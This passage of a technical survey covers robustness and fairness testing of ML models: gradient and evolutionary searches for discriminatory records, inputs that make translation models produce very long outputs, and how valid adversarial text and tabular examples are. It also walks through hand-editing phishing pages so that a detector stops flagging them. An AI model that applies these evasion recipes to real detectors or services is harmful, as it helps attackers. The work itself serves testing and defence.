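where $e$ and $e'$ are the old and new embeddings. A swap that raises both losses equally scores zero.

The researchers tested ADF on classifiers that label online comments as toxic or not. The classifiers were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. In one test with 1,000 comments that mentioned a country, random replacement produced 29 discriminatory pairs, ordinary HotFlip produced 308, and ADF's version of HotFlip produced 401. ADF's local phase also succeeded more often than random replacement, but computing gradients took time. In 10 of 16 tests, a faster version of ADF took longer than random replacement to find 5,000 discriminatory texts.

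The similar words were not always synonyms. In one comment about racist terms, ADF replaced "Jews" with "Gypsies", from a list that also included "Nazis" and "Germans". The correct label for the new comment may differ from the seed's, but the test only requires both versions of the new comment to have the same correct label. Word lists can also fail here, because a listed word such as "black" may refer to a colour.

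### EIDIG and later methods

*Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) introduced EIDIG, a modified version of ADF. According to the survey *Fairness Testing* (2022), the changes include a momentum term in the search, similar to CAPGD's, and fewer gradient calculations in the local phase. *MAFT* (2024) adds that EIDIG is faster because it doesn't backpropagate through the loss function. EIDIG's developers reported that it found 19% more discriminatory records than the best earlier method, at about 2.2 times the speed.

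Whether ADF or EIDIG finds more discriminatory records depends on the data. In *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (2022), ADF found an average of 3,621 over seven tests and EIDIG found 3,097. EIDIG did better on the census data, and ADF did better on the bank data and on COMPAS, a set of criminal records. With a better way of choosing seeds, the averages rose to 4,228 for ADF and 4,285 for EIDIG, so the seeds mattered more than the choice of method. On average, 4.1% of random seeds, 11.2% of clustered seeds and 41.5% of seeds from the new method produced an initial discriminatory record.

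*Dissecting Global Search* likewise found that improving the global phase helped more consistently than improving the local one. Its method uses a genetic algorithm for the global phase and a light random search for the local phase. *MAFT* still follows a gradient but estimates it from the model's outputs, and it matched EIDIG without access to the weights.

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) introduces CausalFT, a method that changes the definition of a failure. CausalFT first estimates which unprotected column is most strongly affected by the protected one and also influences the label. For age, this might be marital status. It then lets the two records differ in both columns and searches over the rest. Adding it to six existing generators improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 cases. Some of the gain may come from the looser definition, because a lender could have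 a legitimate reason to treat married and single applicants differently.

### When the other person could not exist

Changing only the protected attribute can produce an impossible record. The census data has a column for family relationship, so changing a husband's sex to female creates a female "husband", a combination that the data does not contain. The model's prediction for such a record doesn't show how it treats real women.

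In *FairLay-ML*, Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) give an example of a man who works 80 hours a week as a cleaner. When they changed his sex, the model's prediction fell from above $50,000 to below it. When they also changed "husband" to "wife", the prediction went back above $50,000, so the apparent discrimination disappeared.

They then checked 100 test cases by hand, adjusting the related columns. The simple test had flagged 10 of 49 fair cases as unfair (a false positive rate of 20.4%) and missed 14 of 51 unfair cases (a false negative rate of 27.5%). Impossible records therefore hide discrimination as well as causing false alarms.

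One remedy is to change the linked columns too. The definition of discrimination in *Fairness Invariants* (2026) allows this for attributes that depend logically on the protected one. This works for "husband" and "wife", but somebody has to identify the dependencies.

*TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) learns from data how other columns depend on the protected attribute. It first measures the mutual information between the protected attribute and each other column, which is zero if the two are independent. If no value exceeds 0.1, it changes only the protected attribute. Otherwise, it trains one network to compress records into vectors and another to reconstruct them. It also trains a third network to predict the protected attribute from each vector, and trains the first to make those predictions fail. It can then reconstruct a person's record with a different sex, adjusting only the columns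 that depend on sex.

When TabChange changed the sex in census records, 99.8% of the resulting records satisfied rules that the researchers had mined from the data. An older generative model reached 100%, but its records were further from the originals (an average distance of 3.47, compared with 2.75 for TabChange). Across seven datasets, TabChange produced the closest valid record more often than the other methods in 8 of 11 tests.

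TabChange did less well on the German credit data. All the measured links there were weak, so it changed only the protected attribute, and 43% of the records for age and 45% for sex satisfied the mined rules. Comparing columns two at a time may have missed rules that involve several columns, but some of the original records may also have broken the rules.

*Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) aims to avoid unrealistic records, such as a loan to a 10-year-old. Its method, LIMI, searches the latent space of a generative model, which contains the vectors from which the model produces records. LIMI generates many records, classifies them with the tested model, and fits a flat boundary between the two classes in the latent space. It then moves random vectors to that boundary and tries a point on either side. The records should resemble the real data because they all come from the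 generative model.

LIMI found about 9.4 times as many discriminatory records as earlier methods on average, and the records were closer to the real data. But it creates the second record of each pair by changing only the protected attribute. Dahal and Kacker point out that the second record may be unrealistic even when the first is realistic.

Changing linked columns may change the decision for a legitimate reason. If a program gives the female copy a lower income because women in the data earn less, a lender could defend rejecting her on income alone. The lender would then be using a correlation that reflects past discrimination to excuse the model. Changing "husband" to "wife" is safe because it follows from what the words mean. For columns that are only correlated, a tester should report the result both with and without the adjustment.

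### Outputs that are too long

Translation and captioning models determine when their output ends. An input that makes them continue for hundreds of words wastes computing time and may break software that expects a short answer. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested the rule that every input in a given set must produce an output of no more than $K$ tokens. The oracle can check an output against this rule just by counting its tokens.

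The length itself has no useful gradient because it changes in whole tokens. The models in this work choose the highest-scoring token at each step and stop when that token is the end marker. The researchers therefore minimised

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} \max\left(o_t[\text{end}] - \max_{z \neq \text{end}} o_t[z],\ -\epsilon\right)$$

where $o_t[z]$ is the score of token $z$ at step $t$. Each term measures how far the end marker is ahead of its best rival. Suppose $\epsilon = 1$ and the differences at three steps are −2, −0.5 and 1.2. The model stops at the third step. The first term is already at its limit of −1 and has no gradient, so the search works on the other two.

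For images, this score works with ordinary PGD. For text, Wang and colleagues chose which positions could change, relaxed the tokens there with the Gumbel-softmax and drew real tokens at the end. They tested three models:

- A small network that lists the one to three handwritten digits in an image. Neither PGD nor random search could lengthen its output when each pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1, could change by at most 0.01. With a limit of 0.1, PGD made the network read "6, 1" as "6, 1, 1".
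- Show-and-Tell, a captioning model trained on captions of up to 20 words. On 500 photographs, with a limit of 0.5 per pixel, PGD found only one caption longer than that, with 25 words.
- A German–English translation model, tested on 100 sentences whose normal translations had at most 75 tokens. When every input token could change, about 10% of the searches found a translation of more than 100 tokens. One three-token input produced 575 tokens.

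With every token free to change, the gradient search found roughly 40 times as many long translations per model run as random search did, without counting the extra computation for the backward passes. The gradient search found about ten in 80,000 steps, while random search found three in a million runs. Wang and colleagues write that the gradient search found long translations 1,000 times more often, but they compare a search of 800 steps with a single random try. The gradient search was less successful when fewer tokens could change, whereas random search found 79 long translations when only 30% of the tokens could change.

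Converting the result back to text was the main difficulty. When the researchers let the search move embeddings freely, without mapping them back to real tokens, every attempt produced an output of more than 500 tokens, so the rounding gap was large.

The successful inputs were mostly nonsense. One sentence about handing over a weapon became a string of German and English fragments, and the model repeated "names" until the output was hundreds of tokens long. Such an input would be useless for a wrong-label test because it has no correct translation. It still makes the output exceed a length limit, and an attacker could use it to overload a translation service.

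Wang and colleagues also wrote a verifier, which can prove that no input in a set breaks the rule. It describes the network by linear equations and inequalities, using variables that must be 0 or 1 to record whether each unit is active and which token the model outputs at each step. A solver then searches for the input that keeps the end marker's score furthest below the highest score of any other token over all $K$ steps. If the end marker still scores highest at some step for that input, no input in the set can produce a longer output.

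The verifier proved many of the digit images safe for small pixel changes. For larger changes, it often reached its limit of 30 minutes per image without finding either a proof or a failure. The researchers had developed it partly to find out whether captioning models were robust or the attack was weak, but they ran it only on the digit network, so that question remained open for Show-and-Tell.

### What a failure proves

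The meaning of a failure depends on the oracle that detected it.

| Oracle | What a failure shows | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Seed's label | The model is wrong on this input | The change altered the right answer |
| Disagreement between models | At least one model is wrong | The input has no clear right answer |
| Changed protected attribute | The decision depends on that attribute | The second person could not exist |
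| Output length | The output exceeds the limit | The limit is too low for this input |

The number of failures found doesn't show how common they are. Zhang and colleagues estimated this separately by testing random records. On the census data with age as the protected attribute, 10.88% of random records were discriminatory, compared with 52% of the records that ADF generated. Retraining the model on a sample of the discriminatory records found with ADF reduced the rate among random records from 10.88% to 2.26%. Both rates among random records are for random combinations of column values, not real applicants.

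If a search finds no failures, the model may have none, or the search may be weak, as C-PGD was on the credit data. A verifier can determine whether failures exist in models small enough to analyse. Verifiers also exist for individual discrimination, and *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) combines testing with verification in one tool, PyFair.

Even a proof covers only the rule the tester wrote down. If a developer deletes the sex column, no test that changes only that column can find a discriminatory pair, but the model can still infer sex from "husband" or "wife". Yu and colleagues note that models often use zip codes as a substitute for race in the same way.

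## Whether the generated inputs are valid tests

A search can report thousands of failures, but a failure points to a fault in the model only if the input is a fair test. There are four separate demands that an input may have to meet:

1. It is well formed. A text consists of real tokens, and a table record has a legal value in every column.
2. It obeys the rules of its domain, such as grammar or the equation for a loan instalment.
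3. Somebody could produce it in reality.
4. Its right answer is the one the oracle assumes, which is usually the seed's label.

An input can meet some of these requirements and fail others. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a film review that replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike", changing the classifier's prediction from positive to negative. Every word is real, the sentence is still grammatical, and anyone could type it. But the new review no longer praises the film, so "negative" is correct and the test hasn't found a real error.

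Suppose a search on tabular data changes the loan applicant from a tenant to a home owner and raises the amount from 12,000 to 12,900, and repair then sets the instalment to 358.33. The record is well formed and satisfies the instalment equation. Another applicant could submit it, which is enough for a tester who wants any record that the model gets wrong, but the tenant could not submit it truthfully, so it doesn't show what this applicant could do to change the decision. The correct decision is also unknown, as it is for any altered loan record.

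The purpose of a test determines how many of the demands apply. A nonsense text is enough to show that a translation model's output can exceed a length limit. Morris and colleagues note that someone trying to get past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, while people who share an illegal PDF don't mind if the changes are visible. The fourth demand always applies to ordinary wrong-label tests.

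### Automatic filters for text

Only people can reliably judge whether a text has kept its meaning, but a search involves too many swaps for people to check them all, so attacks use automatic filters, usually of three kinds.

Synonym lists restrict which words can replace which. Some attacks take their lists from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Others use nearby words in the counter-fitted embeddings described earlier, or words that a masked language model predicts in the original word's place. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that a large share of the replacements produced by four common methods are ungrammatical or change the meaning. One reason is that the methods using WordNet ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses. *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a filter missing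 the sense of a word, in which an attack changed a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in after it is "100% charged" to one about an iPhone that is "100% indicted".

A masked language model can also propose words that fit the sentence but change its meaning. Both "good" and "dull" fit the gap in "film was ___", and training a model to fill gaps doesn't make it favor the word that preserves the original meaning. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports that taking the model's top 48 or 50 proposals doesn't work without a separate limit on word similarity. For every attack in the paper, crowd workers tended to disagree that the new words preserved the meaning.

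Sentence similarity filters turn the original and altered texts into vectors and require a minimum cosine similarity between them. Most of the words are the same in both texts, so changing one word may barely affect the similarity. A word and its replacement can also have similar embeddings despite differing in meaning. Huang and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.846 between "accept" and "reject" in BERT's embeddings, and 0.978 between "Tom" and "Jack".

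Their own filter, AEON, therefore also compares short passages around each change. Its score is 0.1 times the lowest passage similarity, plus 0.2 times the average passage similarity, plus 0.7 times the similarity of the whole texts. If one word changes in a long review, the whole texts might have a similarity of 0.98 and the passages around the change only 0.60. The score is then about 0.87 instead of 0.98, which makes the change easier to detect.

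Fluency filters use a grammar checker or a language model to reject unnatural text. AEON hides each token in turn and uses BERT to compute how probable that token is in its context. The score is 0.6 times the lowest probability plus 0.4 times the average. If the five tokens of a sentence have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.01, the average is 0.66, but the score is only 0.27 because the least probable token gets extra weight. If the last token had a probability of 0.8, the score would be 0.75. A fluency filter can't detect a changed meaning, because "film was dull" is as fluent as "film was good".

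### What human readers found

Morris and colleagues checked the results of two attacks that use such filters. TextFooler replaces the most important words one by one, and GeneticAttack combines and mutates altered texts over several generations. For each attack and dataset, the researchers took 100 texts that had fooled a classifier and showed each one beside its original to ten crowd workers. The workers rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

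The researchers required an average of at least 4, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. The wording of the question affects the ratings. Earlier studies often asked how similar two texts were, and people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter filters. They raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole texts, and rejected any swap that introduced a grammatical error. They reran TextFooler's search with these limits on BERT classifiers.

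| Data | Success, original filters | Success, strict filters | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

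Removing the limit on word similarity raised the success rate the most, back to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar check raised it by less than two percentage points.

Strict filters also reject good tests, so the true rate of valid failures could be higher than the strict figures. These results therefore don't prove that the classifiers were nearly robust. In one review, the original attack changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and the classifier's prediction switched from negative to positive. Many readers would probably accept that swap, but with the strict filters the search found no change to that review that fooled the classifier.

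The choice of filters can also distort comparisons between attacks. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but this apparent advantage came from looser filters. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same filters on short film reviews, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose filters and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

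In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) used nine word-replacement attacks against classifiers for three collections of film and business reviews. They surveyed 378 adults about texts of up to 50 words. In the first part of the survey, each participant read five altered and five original texts, one at a time and in random order. For each text, they labelled the sentiment as positive or negative and judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

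| Attack | Type | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% | 65.5% |
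| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| All altered texts | | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Original texts | | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Readers also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.2% of the original texts, so the changes probably account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on the altered texts. On texts altered by BAE and CLARE, readers agreed with the label barely more often than chance. This fits the warning that a word can suit its context without preserving the meaning.

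The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the original label. This supports the earlier point that a limit on the size of a change cannot serve as the oracle for text. Texts with more changes looked more suspicious, however. When participants thought a computer had altered a text, they identified 45% of the replaced words without knowing how many there were.

Huang and colleagues measured false alarms on sentiment classifiers and on models that compare two sentences or questions. They ran four testing methods on five datasets, producing 8,000 altered texts, of which 3,262 appeared to cause errors. They sampled 500 of these and had three workers answer the same question as the model for each one. In 44% of cases, the workers' majority answer differed from the label that the test assumed. The workers also found that 71% of the texts no longer meant the same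 as the originals, 57% were unnatural, and only 15% had neither problem.

Filtering with AEON lowered the share of false alarms from 44% to 26.2%. This saves useful work for a tester who checks the results by hand, but more than a quarter of the remaining failures would still be false alarms.

The gap between 71% and 44% also shows that an edit can change a text's meaning without changing the right answer. Changing "at home" to "at cinema" changes where someone watched a film, but not whether their review is positive. The same edit could matter if the task were to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Morris and colleagues point out that an edit can also preserve the meaning but change the right answer, as when "wherefore" replaces "why" and the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's. A wrong-label test requires the right answer to stay the same, so testers should ask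 people to do the model's task as well as compare meanings.

A smaller check in *Double Perturbation* (2021) suggests that a synonym swap is less likely to preserve a review's sentiment once the surrounding text has changed. Annotators judged the sentiment of reviews before and after a swap. Their answer stayed the same for 85% of the original reviews, but only 71% of those that a search had already altered.

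The attacks that Morris, Dyrmishi, Huang and their colleagues studied do not follow gradients, but the findings are still relevant because gradient searches use the same kinds of candidate lists and filters. In the two human checks of gradient attacks described earlier, readers coped well with HotFlip's misspellings but often disagreed with the labels assumed for TextGrad's altered reviews. All these studies used old classifiers. This matters less here than in a test of robustness because the figures measure how people react to swapped words, but a more robust model might push the search towards stranger swaps and so produce more false alarms.

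### Rules learned from data

Few readers can tell at a glance whether a table record is possible, so testers need written rules. They often get the rules that link columns through constraint mining, which extracts rules from existing records.

In their general form, the denial constraints that Ben-Tov and colleagues mined compare one record with another. A rule for the loan table might forbid a loan from having a smaller instalment than another loan if its amount is at least as large and its term is no longer. If the data contain the seed, a loan of 12,000 over 36 months with an instalment of 333.33, this rule excludes a loan of 12,900 over 36 months with an instalment of 320. But a mined rule can be true and still allow impossible records. This one allows the same loan with an instalment of 350, although the correct instalment is 358.33.

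The mining program, FastADC, accepts a rule even if up to 1% of the training data violates it, so that a few faulty records can't eliminate a good rule. To make checking new records faster, Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the rules, preferring short ones that many records support and few break, and kept 5,000 for their main rule set. Checking a new record against all of the roughly 39,000 bank clients in the training data would still take nearly 200 million comparisons, so they compared it with only one training record for each rule.

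Valiant's algorithm starts from all possible rules of the form described earlier and deletes every rule that any training record breaks. Since a record needs to match only one of the values in a rule, a bank client who matches on marital status can have any values in the other ten columns. Changing one column to an impossible value breaks the rule only if that column was the only match.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared rule sets by two measures. If $X$ is the set of all records that could really occur and $T$ is the set of rules, then $T$ is complete if every real record satisfies it and sound if every record that satisfies it is real:

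$$\text{complete: } x \in X \Rightarrow x \models T \qquad\qquad \text{sound: } x \models T \Rightarrow x \in X$$

Here $x \models T$ means that record $x$ satisfies all the rules in $T$. An incomplete rule set rejects some possible records, and an unsound rule set accepts some impossible records.

Nobody has a list of all possible records, so the researchers estimated both measures. They estimated completeness as the share of unused real records that satisfy the mined rules. To estimate soundness, they changed the records that passed to break a rule known to hold, which they called a golden constraint, and measured the share of these changed records that the mined rules rejected. The table gives the results for 1,500 bank clients, with the harmonic mean of the two measures (F1) in the last column.

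| Rules | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Denial constraints, main set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% | 81.2% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% | 25.2% |

The largest set caught every broken record but rejected more than 85% of real clients. The main set is a compromise, but it would still reject about one real client in eight, so a tester who relies on it would discard some valid tests.

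The soundness figures depend on four golden constraints that earlier researchers wrote for this table. One requires students to be single and at most 35 years old. Another requires administrators to have a secondary education. Every administrator in the data fits this rule, but a real one could have a degree. A soundness of 75.1% therefore measures agreement with these four rules, not all of which must hold outside the data.

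### How weak rules inflate success rates

The feasible success rate counts records that fool the model and satisfy the available rules, so weak rules let in many impossible records. Suppose a search produces 100 records that fool a model, 30 possible and 70 impossible. If each rule set accepts possible and impossible records at the same rates as it did for the bank clients, Valiant's rules would accept all 30 possible records and 64 of the impossible ones, and the search would appear to have found 94 valid failures. The main set of denial constraints would accept 26 possible and 17 impossible records, 43 in total.

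Ben-Tov and colleagues observed the same effect when they ran CaFA on the bank data with rule sets of different quality. The feasible success rate fell from about 78% with a rule set whose F1 score was about 13% to about 30% with one whose score was about 80%. Neither figure is the real success rate, because the weak set accepts impossible records and the strong set also rejects possible ones. A tester can compare feasible success rates from two studies only if both used the same rules, and should report completeness and soundness alongside the rate.

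### Eleven phishing sites

The most direct way to find out whether a record could exist is to build the object it describes. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this with 11 recent phishing sites from PhishTank, a public archive. They wrote code to compute each site's features, because the published dataset included none. They then ran the attack and used each altered record as a guide for editing the site's page and address by hand.

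For one phishing site, the recipe was to lengthen the address from 112 to 113 characters, reduce the number of digits in it from 15 to 14, and make the page use the "mailto" function. The researchers put the function in a part of the script that never runs, so the page looked and worked as before, but the detector no longer flagged it. This test meets all four demands because the modified page really exists and still steals passwords, so "phishing" is still the right answer.

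Up to six of the 11 sites (about 55%) evaded the detector after such edits. With so few sites, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 83% if they were a random sample. The researchers also made the edits and judged their feasibility themselves, so a more skilled or persistent web developer might have succeeded with other recipes.

The mined rules did not make CaFA more successful when it changed few columns. Some recipes that satisfied all the mined rules were still impossible to carry out, because the rules lacked finer relations between the kinds of links on a page. The mining program compared each column only with the same column in another record, so it could not directly express the limit on the combined share of empty and external links. The researchers had to write that limit themselves.

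Changing few columns helped because, as with freezing, it gave the search fewer chances to break rules, including unwritten ones. It also meant less work, because editing link addresses is easier than editing several interdependent parts of a page. For a new table, a tester might therefore do better to limit the number of changes and write a few rules with an expert than to mine thousands of rules.

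### Discounting implausible records

Such rules accept or reject a record outright. AURORA, the tool Silva and colleagues used in the network intrusion tests described earlier, instead gives less weight to attacks whose records seem implausible. It checks for three errors in one-hot columns: an entry other than 0 or 1, more than one active entry, and no active entry. It also measures how far the altered records are from the originals.

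The tool sets a threshold $T$ for this distance, equal to 2 for each categorical column plus the median size of each numeric column. The 2 allows for one change of category, which alters two one-hot entries. Errors in one-hot columns add to the distance of records beyond the threshold. If the distance exceeds the threshold by $x$, AURORA multiplies the attack's success rate by

$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x = 0 \\ 1 - 0.9x/T & \text{if } 0 < x \le T \\ T / (20(x - T/2)) & \text{if } x > T \end{cases}$$

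The HopSkipJump attack, run without column rules, had a distance of 147.22 and a threshold of 4.03, so $x = 143.19$ and $w = 0.0014$. This reduced its success rate from 81.8% to 0.12%.

AURORA's distance is a median over the altered records, so all the records from one attack receive the same weight. If an attack produced a few valid failures among many invalid records, the valid failures would have almost no effect on the score.

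The tool also misses many impossible records. The intrusion data have two categorical columns, the network protocol and the state of the connection. Changing both adds 4 to the distance, just under the threshold, so AURORA would give full weight to any combination of protocol and state, including one that never occurs in real traffic. It would also accept a loan record with the wrong instalment if the error were small. Silva and colleagues leave rules that link columns to future work. Their score helps detect attacks that ignore column types, but a high weight does not show that a record could exist.

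### Whether invalid inputs are still useful

An invalid input can't count as a failure, but it may still help to train a better model. Developers often add adversarial examples to a model's training data to make it more robust, which is called hardening. Realistic examples are slow to generate. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) compared the time needed to generate one example in three fields.

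| Field | Unrealistic attack | Time | Realistic attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 0.15 s | TextFooler | 0.7 s |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | 0.12 s | FENCE | 0.95 s |
| Malware | PGD | 0.002 s | AIMED | 45.3 s |

FENCE changes traffic features within the domain's rules, and AIMED edits actual Windows programs. Realistic attacks take more engineering, because an expert has to write the constraints or devise edits that keep a program working.

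The researchers hardened models on easily generated but unrealistic examples, then tested them with realistic attacks, using seven datasets. The hardening protected botnet traffic models effectively, helped text models only partly, and brought little or no benefit to malware models. Generating more unrealistic examples did not solve the problem for text or malware. Whether the text examples are unrealistic is debatable, since people do misspell words, but the examples differ from the synonym swaps in the final test.

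To explain the differences, the researchers compared the direction and the size of the changes. They measured size by what they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{\text{distance from the seed to the altered example}}{\text{distance from the seed to the nearest real example of the target class}}$$

Aggressiveness is the distance from the seed to the altered example divided by the distance from the seed to the nearest real example that the model classifies correctly. If those distances are 3 and 2 units, the aggressiveness is 1.5. In the botnet and text experiments, unrealistic attacks were about as aggressive as realistic ones and moved examples in similar directions. In the malware experiments, unrealistic attacks moved examples much less far and in different directions, so hardening on the resulting examples trained the model to resist changes that the realistic attack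 did not make.

The harm an invalid training example does also depends on which of the four demands it fails. An impossible record may do little harm if its label is right, but a text whose correct label has changed teaches the model a mistake, because it still carries the seed's label. In the example at the start of this section, the model would learn to treat "baffling" as praise for a film.

Results from Morris and colleagues are consistent with this concern. From 9,595 training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples with its original filters, but only 825 with the strict ones. Adding the larger set to the training data slightly lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding the smaller set slightly raised it. Neither set made the classifier significantly more robust. The sets differed in size as well as quality, so we can't conclude that wrong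 labels caused the drop.

A developer can therefore try hardening a model on invalid inputs that take little compute to generate, provided that their labels are still right, but needs valid inputs to test whether the hardening worked. If the developer had hardened a malware detector on PGD examples and then tested it only with PGD, the test could not have revealed that the detector was still vulnerable to edited programs.

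## Gradient search compared with gradient-free search

A tester who has to round, repair and check every gradient-based change might do as well without gradients. Gradient-free search works by trial and error, changing an input, running the model and keeping the changes that help.

Gradients can save computation because one backward pass gives a slope for every input value at once. The botnet data from earlier have 756 features, so estimating the same slopes by slightly changing one feature at a time would take 757 model runs, including one for the original record. A forward and a backward pass together usually take about as much computation as three runs.

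That advantage matters less if the gradients are inaccurate. They are poor at predicting the effect of large input changes, and in *ADAPT*'s measurements the swaps that helped were spread almost evenly over the top 1,024 gradient ranks. In tabular data, rules that link columns can forbid a step in the gradient's direction, and tree-based models have no useful gradient. Direct comparisons so far are mixed. On tweets, particle swarm search succeeded as often as CGDTest but was much slower, while FEAT needed far fewer model runs with gradient-based shortlists than with random ones.

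### MOEVA's evolutionary search

The strongest gradient-free rival on tables is MOEVA (Multi-Objective Evolutionary Adversarial Attack), the genetic search that easily beat C-PGD in the first tests of both. It needs only the model's output probabilities and the table's rules. Starting from copies of the seed, it repeats these steps, by default for 100 generations:

1. Combine pairs of records and change some values at random, to make 100 new records.
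2. Run the model on each new record.
3. Give each record three scores: the probability of the right answer, the distance from the seed and the total penalty for broken rules.
4. Keep the best 200 records as parents for the next generation.

Lower is better for all three scores, and MOEVA never adds them together. One record beats another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose the population includes these three:

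| Record | Probability of the right answer | Distance from the seed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

A beats B. Neither A nor C beats the other, because C fools the model more strongly but breaks a rule. The search can keep both, and a later combination may have C's effect on the model without breaking the rule. If too many records are unbeaten, the selection algorithm, R-NSGA-III, uses reference points to choose among them. The tester therefore doesn't have to find a weight that balances the penalties against the model's score, which was one of the difficulties with C-PGD.

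### CAA and its 20 settings

Simonetto and colleagues combined the two kinds of search in Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA). It runs CAPGD, their improved gradient attack, on every seed, then runs MOEVA only on the seeds where CAPGD found no valid failure. They tested it on four datasets with five networks each. A success from either method had to satisfy all the rules and lie within an L2 distance of 0.5 from the seed.

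CAPGD took 1 to 9 seconds per setting, and MOEVA took 48 to 165 seconds. CAPGD was stronger in 10 of the 20 settings, meaning it left the model with lower accuracy. MOEVA was stronger in 8, and they tied in 2. The table gives some of the results, with running times in brackets. VIME is a network that learns partly from unlabelled records.

| Data | Model | Before any attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
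|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% (1 s) | 18.2% (75 s) | 8.9% (17 s) |
| Credit | VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% (1 s) | 24.1% (49 s) | 2.4% (13 s) |
| Credit | TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% (5 s) | 10.7% (124 s) | 7.9% (83 s) |
| Intensive care | TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% (5 s) | 13.9% (77 s) | 5.3% (25 s) |
| Botnet traffic | VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% (4 s) | 40.8% (107 s) | 40.8% (116 s) |
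| Botnet traffic | TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% (7 s) | 0.0% (157 s) | 0.0% (182 s) |

Across all the settings, CAPGD found valid failures for 477 seeds that MOEVA missed, and MOEVA found them for 953 that CAPGD missed. This is why CAA, which combines the two, usually beat both. CAA was also up to five times as fast as MOEVA alone, because CAPGD had already handled the easy seeds. The botnet traffic had no easy seeds, so the CAPGD stage saved no time there and added 9 to 25 seconds.

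Gradient-free searches are not always effective. Simonetto and colleagues also ran BF*, a graph search that divides each numeric column into 150 bins. It lowered TabTransformer's accuracy on the phishing addresses only from 93.6% to 93.2%. On the intensive-care data, it ran for 10,472 seconds, almost three hours, and left TabNet's accuracy at 73.1%, whereas CAPGD had lowered it to 10.2% in five seconds. But BF* cut TabNet's accuracy on the botnet traffic to 13.0%, while CAPGD had not lowered it at all.

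### When a failed search looks like robustness

CAPGD had no effect on the five models tested on the botnet data, which has 360 rules, so a tester using only CAPGD would have reported all five as robust. For nearly every record that TabNet had classified correctly, MOEVA then found a valid failure that CAPGD had missed.

Simonetto and colleagues raised the number of CAPGD steps inside CAA from 10 to 100. None of the botnet results changed, and accuracy on the other three datasets fell by at most 3.7 percentage points.

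More generations of MOEVA had a much larger effect. The table shows accuracy on the botnet traffic after CAA with different search lengths.

| Model | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 95.8% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 76.0% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

At the default of 100 generations, RLN looked almost as robust as STG. At 1,000 generations, RLN's accuracy fell to zero, while STG's did not change. These results don't show whether STG is robust or whether a longer or different search would lower its accuracy too.

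The same doubt applies to defences. When Simonetto and colleagues retrained VIME on examples from PGD, its botnet accuracy under CAA rose from 40.8% to 94.0%. RLN also scored 94.0% at the default search length, so only a longer search could show whether VIME's improvement is real.

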